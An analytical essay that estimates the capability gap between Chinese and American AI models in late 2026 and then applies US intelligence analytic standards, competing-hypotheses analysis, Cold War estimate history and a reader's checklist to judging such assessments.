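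No official body has published an overall assessment of K3.1 Pro. NIST's list of updates includes nothing on a Chinese model later than GLM-5.3, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 was about hacking. The last official American estimate of the general gap therefore dates from July.

### The estimates side by side

Sebastian Raschka, an American researcher who writes books about building language models, provides the most recent general estimate. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), he takes a model's score on an Artificial Analysis index and finds the first day a public closed model reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before December 3.

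| Estimated gap | Date (2026) | Source | Measure | Source's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 months | May | CAISI | V4 Pro; nine tests in five fields | American leadership; demand for testing |
| About 2 months | April | DeepSeek's results, as interpreted by CAISI | V4 Pro; tests DeepSeek selected | Selling the model |
| About 6 months | July | CAISI | GLM-5.2; four fields | As above for CAISI |
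| 4–7 months | July | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro; hacking only | Demand for testing |
| 6–7 months | October | Barry | GLM-5.3; hacking only | Attention for Epoch AI's own index |
| About 6 months | October | Jake Sullivan, in The Harvard Crimson | None stated | Defending the chip controls |
| 2–3 months | October | Zhang Yaqin, in China Daily | None stated | National and institutional prestige |
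| About 3 percent | October | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Difference in performance | Selling research; for the newspaper, showing progress |
| About 3 months | December | Raschka | K3.1 Pro; a general index | An audience interested in open models |

### Why the numbers differ

DeepSeek's results and CAISI's describe the same model, V4 Pro, at about the same time, so the six-month difference between them comes from the choice of tests rather than the date. DeepSeek has a commercial interest in making its model look strong, so its error is likely to be in that direction. It was also free to choose tests after seeing its scores, while CAISI was not. CAISI's figure is therefore better, though DeepSeek may also have chosen some tests simply because customers know them.

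Elsewhere in the table, the lag depends heavily on the date used. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's method. A month later it was 93 days behind, although neither it nor the American model it matched had changed. Some sources give the lag at a model's release and others give the current lag, and they rarely specify which.

Zhang's estimate has this problem. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, and it would have been 169 days behind, or five and a half months, by October 9, when China Daily published Zhang's remark. A newer Chinese model may have been closer by then. But Zhang dated the gap of two to three months from "DeepSeek's breakthrough", and Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1 at 130 days behind on its release. So Zhang, whose position gives him a reason to be optimistic, was probably too optimistic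 even if he meant the lag at release.

Sullivan had an interest too, but a biased observer can still repeat a good measurement, and his estimate of six months agrees with CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 and with Epoch AI's range. Since he did not state his source, his estimate should count as a repetition of those figures, not as independent evidence, unless he also had secret evidence.

The choice of tests can change the answer even when nobody has a motive to slant it. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on launch day the model scored 55 on a different index from Artificial Analysis, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 58. On the index Raschka used, which the same firm designed for comparisons over time, K3.1 Pro only drew level with Fable 5.1. The difference between tests was starker in CAISI's late 2025 evaluation of Moonshot's K2 Thinking.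 The model slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test but solved 40 percent of a set of hacking tasks, against GPT-5's 73.5 percent.

A fixed set of tests cannot settle the matter either. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each test can only distinguish between models of a particular era. The best models of 2026 all pass a test from 2024, so it cannot separate them, while every model in 2024 would have failed a test from 2026.

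This also explains why percentages mislead. Suppose an American model solves 75 percent of a test and a Chinese one 50 percent, and a year later they solve 98 and 95. The gap has shrunk from 25 points to three, mostly because the test has become too easy. The American model's odds of solving a task were three times the Chinese model's at the start and are still 2.6 times as high at the end. Bloomberg Intelligence's gap could mislead in the same way. It fell from 15 percent early in 2026 to 9 percent in May and 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, a trend that would put China ahead within months.

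In Raschka's figures, K3.1 Pro scored 337 points, 8 percent below the 368 of Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on December 3. That 8 percent gap corresponded to a lag of about three months. On a test where scores rise more slowly, the same gap could correspond to a lag of a year.

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in date, tests and unit, which leaves little for bias to explain. Bias probably accounts for a good part of DeepSeek's two-month figure and some of Zhang's optimism. Raschka's figure is half of Epoch AI's because they measured different skills in different models, not because of bias.

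### What public tests miss

All these comparisons use models that somebody outside the laboratory could run. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic certainly had one. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organizations that defend software, and its next flagship for general use, Fable 5, did not come out until June. A comparison of public models in May would have missed it. Chinese laboratories have private models too, so the correction works in both directions:

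*gap between best models = gap between released models + American holding time − Chinese holding time*

Mythos Preview suggests an American holding time of at least two months. The Chinese holding time is harder to estimate because Moonshot has not disclosed how long it had K3.1 Pro before putting it on its own service, 12 days before releasing the weights. A laboratory that is short of chips and trying to win customers has less reason to wait, so one month is a reasonable guess.

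Tuning to well-known tests makes both Chinese and American models look better than they are. For V4, the estimated lag differed by six months between the tests DeepSeek chose and those CAISI chose. Raschka's index should be less vulnerable because Artificial Analysis chose the tests, but developers know which tests it uses. The tests can also be flawed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that when Epoch AI reviewed eight tests in October, it verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

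A developer can also make a model look worse. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If that worked, hacking tests will make Moonshot look further behind than it is. Analysts have relied heavily on hacking results because the official institutes test hacking so often, and K3.1 Pro is a reason to rely on those results less.

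The scores barely reflect computing capacity. UK AISI gives every model the same allowance of text to work with, which is fair for comparing models but hides the advantage of a country with enough chips to give its models more. If China has a seventh of America's chips, American companies can run far more copies at once, let them work longer on each problem, and try more ideas for the next model. Cheaper Chinese models offset some of this. The difference in capacity should make an analyst less willing to predict that the gap will close, but it shouldn't change the estimate of today's gap between the best models. Washington's new limits on renting overseas chips to Chinese companies are a further reason for that caution, and so are Chinese laboratory leaders' complaints about chip shortages, even allowing for what they hoped to gain.

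The dispute over distillation matters here only for forecasting, because tests measure what a model can do now, even if it learned from Claude's answers.

### An assessment for early December 2026

The two measurements of K3.1 Pro are the best starting points for estimating how far behind released Chinese models are. Raschka's general index gives a lag of three months, which is probably too low because developers can prepare for public tests. The British hacking test gives about six months, because the American model that K3.1 Pro matched came out in June. That may be too high, since Moonshot says it held back the model's hacking skills. The midpoint is four and a half months, and rounding up to five allows for the weak PortBench scores of earlier Chinese models.

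The best public Chinese model is probably three to seven months behind the best public American one in overall capability, most likely five. About 75 percent confidence in that range seems right. Two months, the figure implied by DeepSeek's own results and the lower end of Zhang's, falls outside it. So does CAISI's spring estimate of eight months, which was sound for V4 but is now out of date.

The estimate has to be wider for the laboratories' best models, released or not. Adding three months for American holding time and subtracting one for Chinese holding time gives a gap of seven months, with a range of four to ten. Because both holding times are largely guesses, the evidence supports at most about 60 percent confidence.

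K3.1 Pro's score on PortBench, or on another demanding test that its developer has never seen, would change the estimate for released models most. CAISI could run such a test now, since the model's weights are public. GPT-5.5, which came out in April, scored 78 percent on PortBench. If K3.1 Pro only equaled that, the gap in software engineering would be nearly eight months. A score around 60 percent, the level of Opus 4.6 in February, would make the gap about ten months and suggest that public indexes greatly overrate Chinese models. If K3.1 Pro instead matched Fable 5.1, which CAISI would have to test alongside it, Raschka's estimate of three months would be close to right.

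## Writing the judgment and guarding against the analyst's own bias

There is roughly a 75 percent chance that the best public Chinese model is three to seven months behind the best American one. That estimate depends heavily on tests of a single model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a reader who saw only the range would not know this. American intelligence agencies have rules about what analysts must tell such a reader, and anyone writing about foreign AI can follow them too.

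### Probability and confidence

The rules come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives the common words for probability fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
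| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, a claim with a 75 percent chance of being true is "likely". Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind that probability are. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both give heads a 50 percent chance. The first should have high confidence in that figure and the second low confidence, because a few dozen more tosses could change the second person's estimate but would barely change the first's. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers mix them up.

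In a 2019 paper, researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, concluded that confidence levels still confused people. Agencies used different criteria for "high", "moderate" and "low", and most reports seemed to default to "moderate". Confidence also can't be completely separated from probability. It makes no sense to call an invasion almost certain and then express low confidence, because weak evidence cannot justify a probability of 95 percent. The researchers even considered dropping the levels. The reason for a confidence level is more useful than the label, because a reader who learns that only one source has seen the chips knows what to look for next.

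A well-defined word can still mislead if readers attach it to the wrong claim. In their 2025 public threat assessment, quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the US agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. The phrase means a probability of 95 percent or more that the strategy exists, not that it will succeed. A year later the agencies wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". ODNI tells analysts to point out changes of judgment in recurring reports, so readers should assume the judgment had not changed, but the missing "almost certainly" leaves some doubt.

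### Showing the sources

ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206) requires analysts to cite the most original usable source for each claim and to describe what affects the source's quality, such as its access, its motives, the age of its information and the possibility of deception. This description is more helpful than an Admiralty Code rating, which is only a letter and a number.

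ODNI "strongly encourages" but does not require analysts to add a summary of all their sources, covering which matter most and which confirm or contradict one another. When the observers are biased, this summary may be the most valuable part. Without it, six reports that share an origin can look independent, even if each is described carefully. Neither directive explicitly tells analysts to flag a judgment that depends on one source, though the Curveball case gives them good reason to.

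Much of the evidence about foreign AI is public. Federal News Network reported that in December 2024 ODNI issued a further standard on citing public and commercial data, including the output of AI services. But the agencies remove sourcing information from assessments before publishing them, which protects informants and leaves outsiders without the means to judge the conclusions.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

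Consider this sentence: "Analysts assess with moderate confidence that China may have relied heavily on American AI models." "May" is compatible with almost any probability, and "heavily" has no measure. "China" could mean the state or a few companies. The sentence also combines confidence with likelihood and mentions no source. Using the evidence on distillation, an analyst could write this instead:

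> Distillation from American models is unlikely (about 25 percent) to account for more than half of the progress of the best Chinese models since January 2025, but it almost certainly helped some Chinese companies. Confidence in the first judgment is low because no disinterested source has seen the training. Confidence in the second is high because Chinese researchers describe the practice in their own papers. Anthropic is the only source for the figure of 16 million exchanges with Claude. If that figure proved far too high, the first judgment would be stronger and the second would still hold. The main alternative explanation is a mixture of better engineering, new algorithms and chips that Chinese companies smuggled or rented. The first judgment would change to "likely" if Chinese progress slowed sharply after companies lost access to American models while their chip supply held steady,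 or if a controlled training experiment showed that answers from American models produced most of the improvement.

A table can show how the analyst rated the main sources:

| Source | What it could see | Its stake | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Questions sent to Claude, but not the training | Wants tighter chip controls | Good on the number of questions, weak on their effect |
| US security agencies | Unknown; perhaps only the companies' records | Defending government policy | Hard to judge; may not be independent |
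| Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work | Possibly the training | Credit for the developers | Fair, but unnamed |
| Chinese research papers | The authors' own experiments | Little reason to help Washington | Good on whether distillation happens, no help on its share |

The new version is much longer, but an official in a hurry can stop after two sentences.

### The employer as a biased observer

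Analysts assessing other observers' motives work for employers who have an interest in the answer too. An Air Force colonel in 1960 knew which missile forecast would please his superiors, and a policy researcher at an AI laboratory today knows which account of China would help the company in Washington.

Curlee's *What They Want to Hear* (2026), an essay for the legal site Lawfare, argues that firings and lost security clearances are teaching American intelligence officers that only silence will protect their jobs. *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Outside the Beltway, reports a survey in which CIA analysts were concerned about political influence on their objectivity. Their concern should make readers less sure that analysts who don't object agree, though it doesn't prove that anyone altered a particular estimate. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that some analysts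 privately reject an estimate. If they would object openly 80 percent of the time, the chance of hidden disagreement when no one objects is only 8 percent. If fear reduces open objections to 20 percent, that chance is 26 percent.

ODNI has an ombuds who hears analysts' complaints in confidence. Analysts at other agencies must normally try their own agency's procedures first, and the ombuds reports to a senior ODNI official, so the arrangement is weakest when pressure comes from senior officials.

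Analysts can protect themselves a little by writing down a probability, and what would change it, before they learn what their boss thinks. They can then keep each draft and record who changed the number and why. If reviewers were as likely to lower a threat estimate as to raise it, they would raise nine or more out of ten only about 1 percent of the time. Raising that many would suggest a bias somewhere, although the bias could be the analyst's, with the reviewers correcting it.

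### When a dissent is informative

The 36 dissenting footnotes to NIE 11-8-60, the missile estimate of August 1960, advanced the military services' interests, as Parkinson and Potter judged, but the disagreement still mattered to anyone planning American defenses. The Air Force forecast that Soviet planners would have "high assurance" by mid-1961 of damaging most of the American bomber bases in their first salvo. The CIA expected them to reach that point late that year, while the Army and Navy forecast that Soviet missiles in 1961 could devastate only cities.

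State Department intelligence and two Pentagon offices said the truth lay somewhere between the CIA and Air Force forecasts but did not say where. Readers could learn little from that, because almost any outcome within a very wide range would have been consistent with it. The Army's 1957 footnote on the Bison bomber was far more useful because it compared the production rate the forecast required with the rate analysts had observed.

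A self-interested dissent can still be right. In August 1951 the head of naval intelligence objected to a guarded joint estimate and wrote that the Soviet Union was unlikely to choose general war in 1952. The other agencies reached much the same view five months later. In 1966 the Air Force dissented from the main text of an estimate, correctly stating that Moscow wanted at least as many strategic weapons as the United States.

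But the Air Force also kept repeating that Moscow was seeking decisive superiority. According to Garthoff, this dissent appeared in most estimates on the subject for the next thirty years. The dissent stayed the same while the evidence changed, so it mostly reflected the Air Force's own position.

A missing dissent can also mislead. In April 1950 the CIA judged that owning 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. The military intelligence offices and the State Department all objected, and the CIA gave up the judgment within two months. Someone who read only the later estimate would have seen agreement and not known that pressure had produced it.

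### Does analysis of competing hypotheses work?

Intelligence agencies often recommend analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer of the CIA developed to stop analysts from favoring their first idea. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item fits each explanation. The analyst sets aside evidence that fits them all equally well, prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, checks whether that result depends on one or two items, and notes what future events would change it. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process".

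Suppose a laboratory has released nothing for nine months. It may be short of chips, or it may be hiding a finished model. The percentages show how likely each item would be under each explanation:

| Evidence | Short of chips | Hiding a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| It turns away paying customers | Fits (60%) | Conflicts (5%) |
| Its researchers publish less | Conflicts (40%) | Fits (60%) |
| It hires security staff | Conflicts (40%) | Fits (60%) |
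| Its executives sound confident | Conflicts (40%) | Fits (60%) |

An analyst who only counts the items that conflict with each explanation will choose the hidden model, which has one against it, over the chip shortage, which has three. But the evidence from the customers is strong and the other items are weak. If the explanations started out equally likely and the items are independent, the chance of a chip shortage is 78 percent. Heuer warned analysts not to take their conclusion straight from the grid, but using only ticks and crosses makes that more likely.

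Experiments give analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) little support. Dhami et al. (2019) gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem whose right answer the researchers could calculate. Half had been trained in ACH, but they did not follow all the steps, and the evidence that the method reduced bias was mixed. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH with evidence that varied in source reliability and information credibility, as real intelligence does. The probabilities people gave using ACH were no more coherent than those people gave using no particular method.

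Karvetski and Mandel also describe earlier work in which analysts using ACH were marginally less accurate than a control group. A test of the version taught to British intelligence found no significant reduction in confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. ACH did reduce the bias in a 2004 experiment, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, by Dhami, Belton and colleagues, reports that people showed less bias when the explanations ran down the side of the grid and the evidence across the top, the reverse of Heuer's layout.

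A small group of researchers ran several of these experiments, so the results are not fully independent. The experiments also used short, artificial problems. None of this rules out Heuer's more modest claim that a grid leaves a record for others to check, and that record seems reason enough to fill one in.

In the study where users of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) were slightly less accurate, a simple calculation worked better. Researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61 percent. However, averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone shares. For example, the three forecasts for mid-1961 in NIE 11-8-60 average 133 missile launchers, but the Soviets had four.

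### Team B

Another remedy is competitive analysis, in which a second group studies the same evidence and writes a rival estimate. The best-known case is Team B, a 1976 exercise in which outside experts reviewed the CIA's work on Soviet nuclear forces.

A review was justified because the agencies, after overestimating Soviet missile numbers during the missile gap, had gone on to underestimate them. In 1964 they forecast 400 to 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1970, and the real number was 1,371. Even the Air Force had expected only 600 to 900.

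But the people who wanted the review also had a conclusion in mind. Garthoff writes that hard-line members of a presidential advisory board proposed a group with more skeptical views of Soviet aims, while some of them were helping organize a campaign against détente and arms control. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, refused. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed, and the administration left the choice of members largely to critics of détente. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the panel on Soviet objectives.

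Team B was right that Soviet military planners intended to fight for victory if a nuclear war came, and that American analysts too readily assumed Moscow shared their own ideas about deterrence. But a plan for winning a war is weak evidence of a wish to start one, and the panel tended to run the two together. Its more specific claims did badly:

| Team B in 1976 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | They had 235 |
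| They would field a mobile missile-defense system | They did not |
| The CIA was complacent in expecting few SS-16 mobile missiles | They deployed none |
| The civilian economy was unlikely to restrain Soviet strategic forces | Soviet leaders had just cut back the rate of military spending and did not raise it for nine years |

The panel also found it ominous that nobody had detected a new Soviet system for tracking submarines without sound. Garthoff, who had long argued the opposite case, concludes that virtually all of the panel's criticisms were wrong. His conclusion deserves some caution for that reason, but the number of bombers doesn't depend on his opinion.

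Competition might have worked better if a second outside panel had doubted the Soviet threat and both panels had written dated, scorable forecasts. An agency could try this with Chinese AI. One panel could consist of people who think China hides its best models, and the other of people who think it would lose too much by hiding them. Each could predict how the next Chinese release will score on an unpublished test.

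### Leaning toward the worst case

Cold War estimators had some reason for their habit of leaning toward the worst plausible outcome. Officials ignore unlikely dangers, and an analyst who mentions a 20 percent risk of disaster may fear that nobody will act.

Besides wasting money, an overestimate may lead to a buildup that the rival then tries to match. By Garthoff's figures, the United States added 1,060 long-range nuclear missiles and bombers from 1963 to 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 from 1968 to 1972. Moscow might have built them anyway, but the figures are consistent with an attempt to catch up. An overestimate can also misdirect effort, as when American analysts worried about intercontinental missiles while the Soviets were building hundreds of shorter-range ones.

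"Worst case" means different things to different officials. An official who fears a Chinese lead will want the highest estimate of Chinese capability. Another, who fears that American companies will skip safety tests to stay ahead, may think exaggerating the Chinese threat is the more dangerous mistake.

The consequences of being wrong should therefore affect the decision but not the probability. Suppose an analyst estimates a 20 percent chance that a foreign laboratory has a model able to disable power grids. Two officials would each lose 100 units if the model exists and they have done nothing. The first can prevent this by repairing software, at a loss of 10 units. The second can prevent it only by rushing an untested defensive system into service, at a loss of 40 units.

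*act if probability × loss prevented > cost of acting*

Acting prevents an expected loss of 20 in either case, so the first official should act and the second should not. Now suppose the analyst exaggerates and reports 50 percent to be on the safe side. The first official still acts, but the second now mistakenly acts too, spending 40 to prevent an expected loss of 20.

The distortion grows if several people in turn raise an estimate out of caution. If three reviewers each raise it by half, 20 percent becomes 67.5 percent, and the official who receives it may add a margin too. An analyst who wants to warn about a severe but unlikely danger can state the low probability and describe the damage the event would cause. ODNI asks for this kind of alternative when an improbable event could have a large effect.

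### A checklist for reading someone else's assessment

1. Does the main claim have a date, a unit and a scope, so that somebody could later show it was wrong?
2. Does the writer give a probability, or use a word with a stated range?
3. Does the writer explain separately how good the evidence is?
4. What could each important source see for itself, and what did it stand to gain?
5. How many separate origins do the sources have?
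6. If the most important source turned out to be lying, which conclusions would survive?
7. Which statements are observations, and which are assumptions about what the foreign government must want?
8. What is the best rival explanation, and what evidence counts against the one the writer prefers?
9. What result would change the writer's mind, and is anyone in a position to observe it?
10. Has the judgment changed since the last version, and does the writer explain why?
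11. Do dissenters point to particular evidence and give their own figures? If nobody dissents, would it have been safe to?
12. Has the writer raised the probability because the danger would be serious?
13. Would the writer's employer have published the opposite conclusion?
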